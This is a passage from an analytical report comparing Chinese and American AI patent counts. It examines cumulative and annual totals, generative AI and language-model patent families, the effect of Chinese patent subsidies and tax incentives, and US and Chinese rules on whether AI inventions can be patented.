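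An accumulated total includes patents that no longer protect anything, because old patents expire and owners let many others lapse by not paying the fees. The early American patents are therefore better evidence of the field's history than of who can exclude competitors today.

Confusing one year's total with the cumulative total can greatly exaggerate China's position. A post on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, said that China "has accumulated 70% of global AI patents" and cited the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's report. The 70% was China's share of the patents granted in 2023 alone. Its share of all AI patents granted up to then was much lower, because it had granted fewer than the United States for most of the preceding decade.

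### How much of the lead is specific to AI

China leads in patents on almost everything, so a lead in AI patents may show only that it patents heavily. Innovators in China filed 1.9 million applications in all technologies in 2025, 3.9 times the 489,766 filed by those in the United States. These are WIPO's annual figures, as summarised in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (November 2026).

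In Fang and colleagues' data, China's lead in patents overall accounts for all of its lead in AI patents. China granted 3.9 times as many patents of every kind as the United States in 2023 and 3.8 times as many AI patents. AI accounted for 20.5% of Chinese grants and 21.2% of American ones. The gap in the US data should not affect this result much, because it lowers both the AI total and the overall total.

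China's lead in patenting overall explains only part of its lead in AI. It leads by 3.9 to one in all patenting, based on WIPO's totals, and by 6.2 to one in AI, based on Stanford HAI's count, so AI's share of Chinese patenting is about 1.6 times its share of American patenting. The true figure is probably lower, because WIPO counts every application and American owners more often file for the same invention in several countries. In a count of patent families, China's general lead would be larger than 3.9 to one and would explain more of its lead in AI.

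The United States has about the same share of AI patents as of patent applications overall, with 12.1% of Stanford HAI's AI patents and 12.6% of all applications in 2025. China's share is much higher in AI, at 74.2% compared with 49% of all applications, but much of that difference is due to countries other than the United States having smaller shares in AI. Japan, for example, filed about 12% of the world's applications but has only about 4% of the AI patents.

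China's lead is also smaller per person. China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States, so if its lead in total patents is less than 4.1 to one, the United States has more patents per person. Stanford HAI reports 6.95 AI patents per 100,000 people in China and 4.68 in the United States, a Chinese lead of 1.5 to one. South Korea is ahead of both with 14.31. The National Science Board's figures give China a lead of about 2.6 to one per person. Fang and colleagues' figures put the United States slightly ahead, and its lead would be wider with complete US data for 2023.

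The unadjusted figures are still valid. A company that has to search existing patents before launching a product in China must consider all 183,302 new ones, regardless of the country's population. But the patent count is evidence that China has put special effort into AI only if its lead in AI patents is larger than its lead in patents overall, and it is only modestly larger or no larger at all.

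### Generative AI

China has a large lead in generative AI, the newest part of the field, but that lead is shrinking in relative terms. According to WIPO, inventors in China published more than 43,000 generative AI patent families in 2024 and 2025, about three-quarters of the world total and more than in the previous ten years combined. The number of families from the United States rose from about 1,185 in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025.

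WIPO's totals imply that China published at least 24,000 and at most about 30,000 patent families in 2025. The whole world published 18,862 in 2024, so at least 24,000 of China's 43,000 must have come in 2025. The upper limit is the 37,808 published worldwide in 2025 minus about 8,200 from the United States and Japan. (Japan's 3,835 came mostly from SoftBank.) This limit is approximate because WIPO counts a family once for each country where it has an inventor.

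In 2025, China had between 5.5 and 6.8 patent families for every American one. The number of American families grew by 92% a year from 2023 and the number of Chinese families by 64%, which implies that the ratio was higher in 2023, at roughly eight or nine to one. The gap still more than doubled, from about 8,000–10,000 families a year to at least 20,000.

Many of these families are still pending. Because of the delay before publication, most families in the 2025 figure date from mid-2023 to mid-2024.

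### Inventions that owners protect abroad

Only 3,297 of the generative AI families published in 2025, or about 9%, were international families. That number was up from 1,931 in 2023, but total families grew much faster, so the international share fell from about 14%. WIPO says the share is low because Chinese applicants, who produce most of the families, file mainly at home, and because many applicants everywhere start with their domestic market and add other countries later. Some of the newest families may therefore still become international.

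WIPO does not divide the 9% by country. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, states that fewer than 10% of Chinese generative AI applications go abroad. This adds little, because WIPO's totals already show that this share would be only about 14% even if every international family were Chinese.

If American applicants file abroad about as often as applicants from other countries outside China, the same totals imply that China has more international families than the United States only if more than about 3% to 4% of Chinese families are international. MUFG's figure is consistent with a share above or below that threshold. Counting only international families could therefore reduce China's lead of about six to one to almost nothing, or put the United States ahead.

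Neither country has a home advantage at the European Patent Office (EPO), so applications there offer another comparison. Particle News' *EPO Reports Record 2025 Patent Filings as China Climbs to No. 3* lists 47,008 American applications across all technologies in 2025, followed by 24,476 from Germany, with China third. The United States therefore filed at least 1.9 times as many as China, the reverse of the worldwide order. In AI, American applications rose from 632 in 2024 to 799 in 2025, which the EPO (2026) describes as the fastest growth of any major filing country. Across all technologies, however, American applications fell by 1.6% in 2025, while Chinese ones rose by about 9.7%.

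## Language-processing patents after 2020

China and the United States patent a similar mix of AI technologies. The main exception is natural language processing (NLP), which covers translation, search, chatbots and other computing that handles human language. Fang and colleagues find that US grants for NLP rose from almost nothing in the early 2000s to 7,930 in 2020, then fell moderately. China granted few NLP patents before 2020, but the number rose sharply afterwards. Fang and colleagues show the Chinese figures only as a line on a chart, so the size of the rise can only be estimated.

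They note that it coincided with US-led advances in large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products like ChatGPT, and conclude that the United States keeps "a clear advantage" in NLP. Stanford SCCEI goes further and suggests that China is "rapidly absorbing lessons from the LLM wave". However, most of the Chinese patents are too old to be a response to ChatGPT, and missing records could account for much or all of the American decline.

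NLP is also a small category that includes much more than LLMs. The 7,930 NLP patents granted in 2020 were about 2% of the 388,861 US patents of all types, including designs, that the US economic database FRED (2021) lists for that year. Fang and colleagues' example of an NLP patent is a system that splits a web page into pieces, gives each one an identifier and queues them for translation.

### Who owns the patents

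Fang and colleagues rank the owners of NLP patents by their total grants, from 1976 to 2023 in the United States and from 2010 to 2023 in China.

| Rank | US patents | Chinese patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | Baidu |
| 2 | Microsoft | Tencent |
| 3 | Google | Microsoft |
| 4 | SAP | Ping An |
| 5 | Oracle | Alibaba |
| 6 | Amazon | IBM |
| 7 | Facebook | Google |
| 8 | Yahoo | Huawei |
| 9 | AT&T | Advanced New Technologies |
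| 10 | Fujitsu | Tsinghua University |

Three American companies are among the top ten owners of Chinese NLP patents. No other AI field in China has more than one American company in its top ten. The NLP top ten includes only one university, the fewest of any field, whereas machine learning has six.

These rankings favour companies that have patented for a long time, which helps explain why Yahoo and AT&T appear. They do not show who was responsible for China's rise after 2020. IBM's first place in the United States also reflects a lot of older work. In WIPO's data on generative AI, only 220 of IBM's 821 patent families date from 2024 or 2025, compared with 640 of 1,083 for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

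### When the applicants filed

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, could not have inspired inventions patented in China in 2021 or the first eleven months of 2022. China's rise in language-processing patents began after 2020, so something else must have started it.

The answer for the 2023 grants depends on how long China's patent office, CNIPA, took to examine the applications. Its average examination time was 22 months in 2020, according to the legal news site China IP Law Update. The average had fallen to 16.5 months in 2022 and 16.0 months in 2023, according to the *IP5 Statistics Report 2023 Edition* (2024), a joint publication of the world's five largest patent offices.

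These averages measure time from the start of full examination, which can be years after filing. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers, estimates that the whole process usually takes at least two years.

The table below gives estimated filing dates for typical patents granted in the middle of each year. The first Chinese column assumes that examination began on the day of filing, which is sooner than most applicants could manage. The second assumes that it began 18 months after filing, when applications are usually published. The US estimates use average total times of 23.4 months, which China IP Law Update reported in 2020, and 29.5 months, which WIPO reports for 2024.

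| Granted in the middle of | China, examined at once | China, examined after 18 months | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | September 2019 to February 2020 | March to August 2018 | January to July 2019 |
| 2022 | February 2021 | August 2019 | January to July 2020 |
| 2023 | March 2022 | September 2020 | January to July 2021 |

Even a Chinese patent granted on the last day of 2023 would have been filed in August 2022 if its examination began immediately and took the average time.

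Some applications move much faster. The EPO cites a Chinese patent filed on 17 November 2022 and granted on 31 January 2023. CNIPA prioritized 218,000 applications in 2024, according to China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025). That equals about a fifth of the 1,044,777 patents that WIPO says CNIPA granted that year. CNIPA had expanded the scheme, so it probably prioritized fewer applications in 2023, but a minority of the 2023 grants could have been for applications filed after ChatGPT's release.

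Earlier language models fit the dates better. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's LLMs, in 2017 and BERT, a widely used language model, in 2018. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. If Fang and colleagues mean these models, they are right that China's rise coincided with advances in LLMs. But the timing alone is weak evidence that these advances caused the rise, because Chinese patenting was growing in many fields. Their records include application dates, so they could sort the NLP patents by filing year and check whether growth sped up after BERT.

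### Faster examination and the growth of computing patents

CNIPA's shorter examination times would have raised the number of grants even if filings had not increased, because some applications were decided earlier than they otherwise would have been. Xinhua's *China continues to shorten patent review period* (2020) reported that CNIPA planned in early 2020 to cut the average examination time to about 16.5 months by the end of 2022, and to 13.8 months for "high-value" patents. Cutting the average from 22 months in mid-2020 to 16 months in mid-2023 would let CNIPA decide about 42 months' worth of applications in 36 months. With steady filings and a steady approval rate, grants would be about 17% higher during those three years and then return to their previous level.

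An increase of 17% is too small to explain a sharp rise in NLP patents, unless examiners sped up much more in computing than in other fields. There is some sign that they did, since the IP5 Offices report that CNIPA's grants in computer technology, the field that includes most language software, rose by 50% in 2023, while its grants in all fields rose by only 15%. Applications in computer technology grew by just 4% that year. But many of the grants came from applications filed in earlier years, when filings may have grown faster, so these figures do not prove that examiners favoured computing.

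The increase went well beyond language processing. Computer technology made up 16% of CNIPA's grants in 2023, which implies that it contributed about 49,000 of that year's 122,450 additional patents. Fang and colleagues also find that Chinese patents on computer vision, which deals with images and video, accelerated from 2022 while the American number stayed fairly stable. LLMs are unlikely to explain that acceleration. A general surge in Chinese computing patents, which subsidies may have encouraged, would explain the rise in both vision and NLP.

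Separating the effect of LLMs from this surge would require knowing whether NLP patenting grew faster than patenting in the rest of computing, a comparison Fang and colleagues do not make. Grant totals can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with inventors. China IP Law Update's *2024 Annual China Filing Statistics Released* (2025) describes a steep drop in Chinese grants in the first half of 2025, after years of steady growth. The IP5 Offices say that grants show "the production capacity of the offices", while applications depend on users.

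### Did American grants really fall?

Official totals show how large the gap in Fang and colleagues' US data for 2023 is, and that their Chinese data are almost complete.

| Office | Patents in Fang and colleagues' data, 2023 | Official total, 2023 | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO | 227,499 | 315,245 | 27.8% |
| CNIPA | 895,488 | 920,797 | 2.7% |

The official totals come from the IP5 Offices. IFI CLAIMS's *2023 Trends & Insights* separately counts 312,095 US grants, so an error in the official figure does not explain the missing share. That share equals about three and a half months of USPTO grants, possibly because the US data stop in September.

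If NLP patents are as common among the missing patents as among the rest, Fang and colleagues would have found only about 5,700 for 2023 even if the United States had again granted 7,930. The missing patents could therefore account for all of an apparent decline of up to 28% by 2023. Fang and colleagues call the decline moderate but do not say how large it was.

The official total for US patents across all fields was about 10% lower in 2023 than at its 2019 peak. *Patent Grants for 2024* (Crouch, 2024) puts that peak at more than 350,000 utility patents.

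The IP5 Offices report that US grants in computer technology fell by 12% in 2023, but IFI CLAIMS found that the classification code for electronic data processing appeared on patents 3% more often than in 2022. The two figures measure different things, since one patent can carry several codes. A fall of about a tenth in NLP grants between 2020 and 2023 would be in line with US patenting overall, but they could also have stayed level.

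In either case, the US peak reflects decisions companies made years earlier. The average wait for a patent was 23.4 months, so one granted in mid-2020 would typically have been filed around July 2018. Even if the decline by 2023 is real, it would mostly reflect applications filed before ChatGPT's release, and changes in how the USPTO applied the rules on software patents could have contributed to it.

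### How errors affect a small category

Fang and colleagues' NLP classifier did not wrongly flag any of the 199 non-NLP patents in its test, but its true error rate could still be above zero. If it wrongly flags a proportion *p* of non-NLP patents, the chance of seeing no errors in the test is

(1 − *p*)^199

This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so by the usual 95% standard, the test cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 1.5%.

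A false-positive rate of 1.5% would be serious for such a rare technology. The USPTO granted about 350,000 utility patents in 2020, so that rate would produce about 5,250 false positives, or two-thirds of the 7,930 patents that the classifier labelled as NLP. In China, the same rate would produce about 13,400 false positives in 2023.

The older data suggest the false-positive rate is much lower than 1.5%. In the early 2000s the USPTO granted more than 150,000 utility patents a year, so a 1.5% error rate would have led to at least 2,250 patents a year being wrongly classified as NLP. Fang and colleagues describe the number classified as NLP in that period as negligible. China's low counts before 2020 also suggest few false positives.

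A constant error rate could not have produced China's sharp rise either, because false positives would have grown only about as fast as patenting overall. The rise could be partly false if the content of patents changed, for example if applicants began adding a chatbot or a voice menu to patents on ordinary machines.

The classifier could also miss some of the newest work. It was trained on 199 positive examples of NLP, and the USPTO's researchers chose the original set before "large language model" became a common term in patents. The direction of the Chinese trend is probably right, but its size is much less certain.

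### Patents on large language models

WIPO's data run to 2025 and include separate figures for LLMs. They count published patent families, so they do not directly continue Fang and colleagues' series, which counts grants.

| Generative AI families published worldwide | 2023 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 881 | 14,100 | 16 times |
| Text | 3,400 | 11,800 | 3.5 times |
| Software code | 339 | 1,616 | 4.8 times |
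| All generative AI | 14,000 | 37,808 | 2.7 times |

The LLM row counts families by model type and the text row by data type, so many families appear in both. WIPO found more LLM families than text families in 2025 because an LLM can also handle code, speech or images, and some patents do not specify a data type.

Because patents are published after a delay, a response to ChatGPT should appear mainly in the 2025 figures. Only 881 LLM patent families were published worldwide in 2023, so patents explicitly about LLMs are unlikely to have caused much of China's rise up to that year.

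Part of the sixteenfold increase probably comes from a change in vocabulary. WIPO identifies model types from the wording of titles, abstracts and claims, and suggests that applicants now write "large language model" where they might once have written "autoregressive model", a broader term for software that generates a sequence one piece at a time. Patents on BERT and similar models may be missing from the early LLM figures for the same reason. The increase in text families, which is still large, is probably a better guide to the real growth.

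SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, may also have had a big effect on the 2025 count. It has 2,985 generative AI patent families, almost all of which were filed in 2023 and published in 2025. WIPO does not report how many of them concern LLMs, but if all of them did, SoftBank alone would account for about a fifth of the LLM families published that year.

It also does not divide the LLM families by country, but its totals for generative AI make it very likely that China has more of them than the United States. In 2025 the United States had about 4,380 generative AI families of all kinds and China had at least 24,000, which leaves at most about 9,400 for the rest of the world. Even if every American family concerned an LLM, China would have more LLM families than the United States unless more than half of the families from other countries did too.

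### The case for an American advantage

Fang and colleagues' best evidence for an American advantage in NLP is that Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the top ten owners of NLP patents in China, while no Chinese company is among the top ten in the United States. A general American tendency to patent abroad does not fully explain this difference, at least in recent years. Across all technologies in 2023, American applicants received about as many Chinese patents (24,005) as Chinese applicants received American ones (24,044), according to the IP5 Offices.

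The rankings cover many years, though, and American companies had a long head start, so they are good evidence that the United States led in NLP before 2020 but weaker evidence that it still led in 2023. Yearly grants do not strengthen the case that it still led, because American grants were flat or falling while China's were rising fast. If more patents meant better technology, these trends would suggest that the American advantage was shrinking.

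The United States may well have kept its lead in the technology, but the evidence is mainly the LLMs that American companies built, and patents record that work poorly. WIPO found that OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, compared with 2,702 generative AI families for Tencent. OpenAI's filings mostly cover product features, such as image generation and text editing, and WIPO suggests that the company relies on secrecy and speed to protect the rest of its work.

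## Incentives and laws that raise or lower the counts

The gap between Tencent's and OpenAI's patent totals partly reflects how much each company stood to gain from filing. For much of the past 25 years, a Chinese applicant could earn money or professional standing from a patent even if nobody wanted to use the invention. In the United States, court decisions since 2014 have made software patents harder to obtain and to defend. Such rewards and rulings can change a country's patent count without any change in how much it invents.

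### How a Chinese filing could pay for itself

Shanghai began subsidising patents in 1999, after the central government called for more domestic technology. By 2007, 29 of 30 provinces had similar programmes (Dang and Motohashi, *Patent statistics*, 2015).

Around 2010, local governments in most Chinese provinces refunded some or all of the filing fee for a company's invention patent application, and the company kept the money even if the examiner rejected the application. About half of the provinces also helped with the examination fee. If CNIPA granted the patent, about half paid a reward, which ranged from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet.

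The patent can also help the company win a much larger tax cut. Under the national InnoCom programme, companies in eight industries, including software and computer services, can apply to pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25% for three years. This company would save 620,000 yuan a year if it saved the average amount that *Losses from Trade* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports for one large city.

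After a 2008 rule change, officials scored each applicant out of 100, and a company needed 70 points to qualify. Patents and other intellectual property, such as software copyrights, earned up to 30 points. The other 70 were for managing research, bringing inventions to market and growth potential. A company with no intellectual property therefore needed full marks on everything else. One invention patent earned 24 to 30 points, so a company with one needed only 40 to 46 of the other 70. For a company near the threshold, a single patent could be worth 1.86 million yuan over three years.

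Officials counted only patents granted in the previous three years, so a company that wanted to keep its tax status needed new ones. It could buy them, because a purchased patent earned as many points as one developed in-house. Agents advertised that they could find patents for applicants. An inventor who did not qualify for the tax cut could still make money by selling a patent to a company that did.

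However, a company could reach the maximum score with one invention patent or six utility models. The tax cut can therefore help explain why many small companies own a few patents, but not why Tencent and Baidu file thousands.

Since 2000, more than 50 countries have introduced a different tax break, the "patent box". Unlike the Chinese programme, which rewarded the patent itself, a patent box lowers the tax on income a company earns from its patents, so a patent that earns nothing brings no benefit.

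Universities also gave staff awards for patents, and Chinese institutions used patent counts to evaluate people and projects. *CNIPA's Notice on Cancelling Patent Subsidies*, a 2021 post on the intellectual property blog China IPR, mentions shorter prison sentences and local residency permits as other possible rewards.

Local officials had their own reasons to want more patents. Prud'homme, in *China's Government-Set Patent Targets and Performance Indicators*, found more than 10 national and 150 local patent targets, most due by 2015. Chen, Dai and colleagues found that patent applications in Chinese cities surge at the end of the year, and that the size of the surge depends on how the city ranks within its province at that point. They conclude that the surge is mainly caused by competition among officials for promotion and that growth targets intensify it.

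### How much the incentives raised the counts

Dang and Motohashi matched Chinese patent records to a national survey of industrial companies. Because provinces introduced subsidies at different times and in different amounts, they could compare companies that faced different incentives. They estimated this equation for 1,419 companies that applied for at least one invention patent between 1999 and 2008:

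log(patents) = α × log(previous year's research spending) + β × subsidies + γ × other factors + constant

The coefficient β measures how much more companies patent when subsidies are higher, after allowing for research spending, company size and industry. In an early version of the paper, Dang and Motohashi used these estimates to calculate that subsidies raised a typical company's patent applications by 23% and its granted patents by 26% in 2008. The published version puts the increase in patent counts at more than 30%.

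Grants rose as much as applications, even though examiners should reject many of the weaker filings. Dang and Motohashi attribute this to narrower claims. They counted the nouns in the main claim of each of about 60,000 applications, since every added component usually narrows the protection, and found that companies wrote narrower claims where local governments paid rewards for grants. Examiners approve such claims more readily, but competitors can avoid them more easily.

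Patent counts still rose with research spending and were higher at more profitable companies, so the subsidies did not make the counts meaningless. The estimate is limited because a province that introduced generous subsidies may have encouraged patenting in other ways at the same time, and because the data end long before most Chinese AI patents.

Even so, the estimate gives a rough idea of how much subsidies could affect the AI comparison. If subsidies inflated China's 183,302 AI grants in 2023 by 26%, China would have had about 145,000 without them. In Fang and colleagues' data, it would then have 3.0 times as many grants as the United States instead of 3.8, or about 2.1 times instead of 2.7 after a correction for the missing US patents. Li (2012), which Dang and Motohashi cite, found that policies to promote patents raised companies' propensity to patent by as much as 160%. An effect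 that large would remove most or all of China's lead, but 160% is the top of Li's range and refers to applications rather than grants.

Wei and colleagues have stronger evidence on the tax programme because they could use its scoring rules. Companies that owned fewer than six patents or other rights before 2008 had the most to gain from the new rules if they wanted patents for the points, and these companies increased their holdings the most. Patent quality in the city also fell after 2008, as measured by renewals, citations from later patents and contributions to productivity. Officials' scores rose with the number of patents but not with their quality.

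The 2022 version of the study estimates that the programme cost society 59 cents for every dollar of subsidy. The later *Mild Government Failure* (2023) estimates a return of −19.7%, or +7.8% if officials had been able to judge quality. These figures depend on an economic model and data from one city, so they are less certain than the finding that companies responded to the points.

Chinese patents filed near the end of the year also appear to be of lower quality. *The End-of-Year Patenting Rush and Innovation in China* (China IPR, 2021) summarises research by Sun, Lei and colleagues, who found that these patents receive fewer citations from later patents than those filed in other months. The gap widened after 2000, when the government began to include patents in its plans.

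In *Could government lead the way?*, however, Lin, Wu and Wu (2021) compared provinces from 1995 to 2010 and found that subsidies raised both the number of patents and several measures of their quality. Provincial averages could hide the changes that Dang and Motohashi saw in individual patents. Subsidies may also have helped some capable companies to patent for the first time while encouraging others to file trivial inventions.

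Government money for research is different from money for filing patents, and it can lead to more real invention. In 2018, Lily Fang, Josh Lerner, Chaopeng Wu and Qi Zhang first circulated a study comparing China's research subsidies before and after the removal of 42 senior provincial officials for corruption and 52 unexpected changes of leadership in the provincial bureaus that distribute much of the money. SCCEI's *How Anticorruption Enforcement Shapes R&D Subsidies and Firm Innovation in China* summarises the results. Before the changes, a company's spending on travel and entertainment, which the study uses as a sign of corruption, predicted its subsidies better than its merit did. Afterwards, merit mattered more, and an increase in subsidies of one standard deviation was associated with a 56% increase in the company's rate of US patenting.

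US patents are a better test than Chinese ones because CNIPA does not grant them, although some Chinese local governments also paid for patents obtained abroad. The study measures merit by the number of invention patents a company obtained relative to its research spending, so officials who rewarded "merit" may partly have rewarded companies for patenting more.

### The end of subsidies

CNIPA turned against the incentives in January 2021. Its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating* patent applications (2021) criticised local governments that "blindly pursue quantitative indicators". It also banned quotas for patent applications and set dates for ending the payments.

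| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Government agencies tell universities to stop rewarding applications and to phase out rewards for grants |
| January 2021 | CNIPA bans application quotas and limits local subsidies to half of the official fees for a granted patent |
| June 2021 | Deadline for ending all subsidies for applications |
| January 2022 | CNIPA plans to cut the remaining subsidies by at least 25 percentage points a year |
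| 2025 | Deadline for ending subsidies for grants |

Some of the payments continued despite these rules. CNIPA addressed the notice to provincial patent offices and its own departments, so it did not clearly bind city governments or other ministries. In November 2021 the city of Sanya announced new subsidies of up to 5,000 yuan for each Chinese invention patent, according to the National Law Review's *China's Sanya City Issues New Patent Subsidy Measures* (2021). Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) repeated the final deadline, but CNIPA was still working towards "complete elimination" in January 2026, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026). The notice also did not change the 15% tax rate.

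At the same time, CNIPA acted against what it calls irregular or abnormal applications, including near-identical filings, fabricated test results and inventions that the applicant could not plausibly have made. It identified 815,000 in 2021 and 597,000 in 2024, according to the National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property Nation* (2025). The 2024 figure equals about 10% of all applications that year, including utility models and designs. China IP Law Update gives about the same share for 2025. Neither source gives the number that concerned AI.

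In its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, the government also changed its main patent target from invention patents per 10,000 people to "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people. China reached 16 in 2025, and CNIPA's *Chinese Mainland Reaches 2.29 mln High-Value Invention Patents in IP Quality Pursuit* reports that this exceeded the target. The new goal is more than 22 by 2030, according to *China's high-value invention patents reach 2.36 million by end-June* (张, 2026). If the population stays about the same, China will need roughly 730,000 more high-value patents than it had in June 2026 to meet that goal.

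A patent can qualify as high-value if its owner has protected the invention abroad, has kept the patent for more than ten years or has won a national prize for it. It can also qualify because of its field. A July 2026 report by Xinhua lists new-generation information technology, which includes AI, among the "strategic emerging industries" whose patents count. These industries supply more than 70% of all high-value patents. A minor AI patent can therefore help a local government meet the target when an equally minor patent in an unlisted field would not. The new target removes some of the incentive to patent indiscriminately, but it may strengthen the incentive to patent AI or to describe ordinary software as AI.

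### Filings and grants after the reform

Applications for invention patents kept growing after the subsidies for them ended. *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends* (China IP Law Update) provides the application figures, and *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (Wininger, 2026) provides the grant figures.

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention applications from China | 1,344,817 | 1,672,001 | 1,774,890 |
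| Utility model applications from China | – | 3,178,314 | 2,643,090 |
| Invention patents granted by CNIPA | – | 1,044,777 | 971,930 |
| Utility models granted by CNIPA | – | 2,009,657 | 1,461,369 |

Chinese invention applications rose by 32% in five years. The number of utility models, which were a cheap way to collect points, fell steeply, although CNIPA had also begun to check them more strictly. Some applicants may have switched from utility models to invention patents.

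China granted 7% fewer invention patents in 2025 than in 2024. Since applications had been rising, the fall was probably due more to CNIPA's examiners than to applicants. Wininger suggests that the crackdown on irregular applications was one cause, and CNIPA has told its examiners to be stricter about whether an invention is an advance. The state news site 中国网, in *上半年共授权发明专利45.3万件* (2026), reports 453,000 grants in the first half of 2026, which is about 7% below half the 2025 total.

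Fang and colleagues' AI figures cannot show much about the reform, because the subsidies for applications ended in June 2021 and a typical patent granted in mid-2023 was filed between September 2020 and March 2022. WIPO's data on generative AI are more useful. The number of Chinese generative AI patent families grew by about 64% a year between 2023 and 2025, and because of the 18-month delay before publication, nearly all of them were filed after the subsidies ended.

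Application subsidies therefore cannot explain the recent growth in generative AI patents. Other incentives might explain part of it, because rewards for granted patents continued for several more years, the tax cut remained and the high-value target favoured AI. China IPR predicted in 2021 that companies would keep filing without subsidies, since those with few patents could lose their tax status, a stock market listing or a place in a government project. Wider interest in AI after ChatGPT's release would also have raised filings. Direct payments seem to explain less of China's lead than critics often suggest, but nobody has measured how much the remaining incentives explain.

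Chinese companies may have become more selective for a time about filing patents abroad. Managing IP's *Data: China firms' patent filings fall after gov cancels subsidies* reports a drop in their filings at major patent offices and quotes local lawyers who expected the drop to last for years. Chinese applications were growing strongly again in 2025, at least at the European Patent Office.

### Who owns the patents

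The incentives affect patent owners differently, and the largest owners are more varied in China than in the United States. Fang and colleagues find that IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon lead in nearly every area of American AI patenting. In China, private companies such as Tencent, Baidu and Huawei share the top places with universities and state-owned enterprises, especially in hardware and AI applications.

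Private companies are still the largest group of patent applicants in China. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, matched all invention patent applications from 1985 to 2019 to a register of company owners. By the late 2010s, private Chinese companies filed around 40% of the applications, and applicants based abroad filed about 10%. Over the same period, the foreign share of US patents rose from 45% to 55%. An earlier version (2024) finds that private companies and universities account for most of the growth in China.

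By June 2026, about 574,000 Chinese companies owned 4.25 million valid invention patents, according to 中国网, or roughly seven each. That average is equally consistent with many small companies wanting a few patents and with many having a few inventions.

Academic careers and government evaluations influence patenting at Chinese universities more than sales do. In 2025, 10.1% of the universities' patents were in industrial use, compared with 17.2% at research institutes, according to China IP Law Update's *China Reports Progress on Intellectual Property Development in 2025*. The low rate is consistent with the government's complaint that universities patented to meet targets, but it doesn't prove that the inventions are weak, because companies may need years to turn university research into products. By the end of 2025, nine government departments had ruled that institutions should not use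 patent numbers directly as a main criterion for appointments, job titles or university evaluations.

State ownership is a poor guide to quality. Boeing and colleagues used a language model to compare patent texts and estimate which patents influenced the direction of later Chinese work. Since about 2005, patents from state-owned enterprises have scored higher on this measure than those from private companies in the same field and year. Dang and Motohashi's results suggest that rewards for granted patents changed private companies' behaviour more than that of state-owned ones.

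Fang and colleagues find that AI patenting has spread quickly from China's first technology centres to other cities, while in the United States it has stayed concentrated. Nearly every Chinese province had local rewards and targets, which could have contributed to the spread, but engineers and companies moving to cheaper places could also have contributed.

### What American law allows

US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, such as mathematical formulas or basic business practices. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court applied this rule to software. The patents covered using a computer as a middleman in financial trades, so that neither side risked the other failing to pay. The court held that using a middleman was an old idea and that carrying it out on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable.

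Judges and examiners now ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an "inventive concept" that amounts to significantly more than the idea itself. AI inventions often have difficulty passing this test because a neural network is a long series of calculations.

In July 2024, the USPTO published two examples about a recording in which several people speak at once. This problem is similar to the one the imaginary Beijing firm solved for noisy cars.

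The claim that fails covers only converting the recording into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, and using a neural network to turn the spectrogram into lists of numbers. The USPTO treats these steps as mathematics carried out on a computer.

The claim that passes starts with the same steps, then sorts the numbers by speaker, turns them back into separate voices and produces a new recording without the unwanted voice. It also uses mathematics, but to improve how a computer separates speech. A good patent attorney could often turn the first claim into the second by describing more of what the system does. The rule therefore affects how applicants write their claims as well as how many patents they get.

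*Adjusting to Alice* (2020), a study by the USPTO's economists, found that applications in the affected technologies became 31% more likely to receive an initial rejection for ineligibility in the 18 months after the decision. In the year after the USPTO issued more lenient guidance in January 2019, that likelihood fell by 25%. Many applicants who receive an initial rejection later obtain a patent, so neither figure measures the change in grants. By Fang and colleagues' count, AI's share of US patents rose from 15% in 2014 to about 21% in 2023, so the *Alice* decision did not stop companies from patenting AI.

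In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that a company cannot patent the use of generic machine learning in a new setting unless the patent improves the machine learning itself. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations would show. Repeatedly training a model on new data did not count as an improvement, because all machine learning works that way. Under this decision, courts could invalidate many patents on applying a standard model to a particular industry.

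The USPTO took a position more favorable to applicants in *Ex parte Desjardins* in September 2025. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had applied to patent a way of training a model on a new task without making it forget earlier ones. A USPTO board had rejected the claims as abstract mathematics. A review panel that included the agency's director, John Squires, overturned that rejection because the method improved how the model worked and reduced the storage it needed. The panel left a separate rejection for obviousness in place, so the decision did not give DeepMind a patent. In November the USPTO made the decision binding on its examiners and boards, and in December it began adding the decision to the examiners' manual.

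The two decisions are compatible, since DeepMind claimed a better way of training and Recentive claimed a new use for existing methods. However, the USPTO grants patents, while the courts rule on their validity in lawsuits. If examiners apply *Desjardins* generously and judges apply *Recentive* strictly, the number of US AI patents could rise even as they become harder to enforce.

### China's rules for AI inventions

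Chinese law also bars patents on pure ideas, which it calls rules and methods for mental activities. An invention must be a "technical solution", which CNIPA's guidelines define as one that uses technical means to solve a technical problem and has a technical effect. An applicant who claimed a new formula for training neural networks only as mathematics would be refused, but could get a patent by claiming it as part of a system that recognises speech, inspects factory parts or makes a computer run faster.

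This test is probably easier than the American one for companies that apply a known model to an industrial task. Using a standard neural network to find cracks in metal solves a technical problem, so CNIPA would normally then ask whether the idea was new and inventive. Under *Recentive*, an American court might reject the same claim before reaching those questions. Recentive's patents on television scheduling might also have failed in China, because planning broadcasts is closer to a business problem than a technical one.

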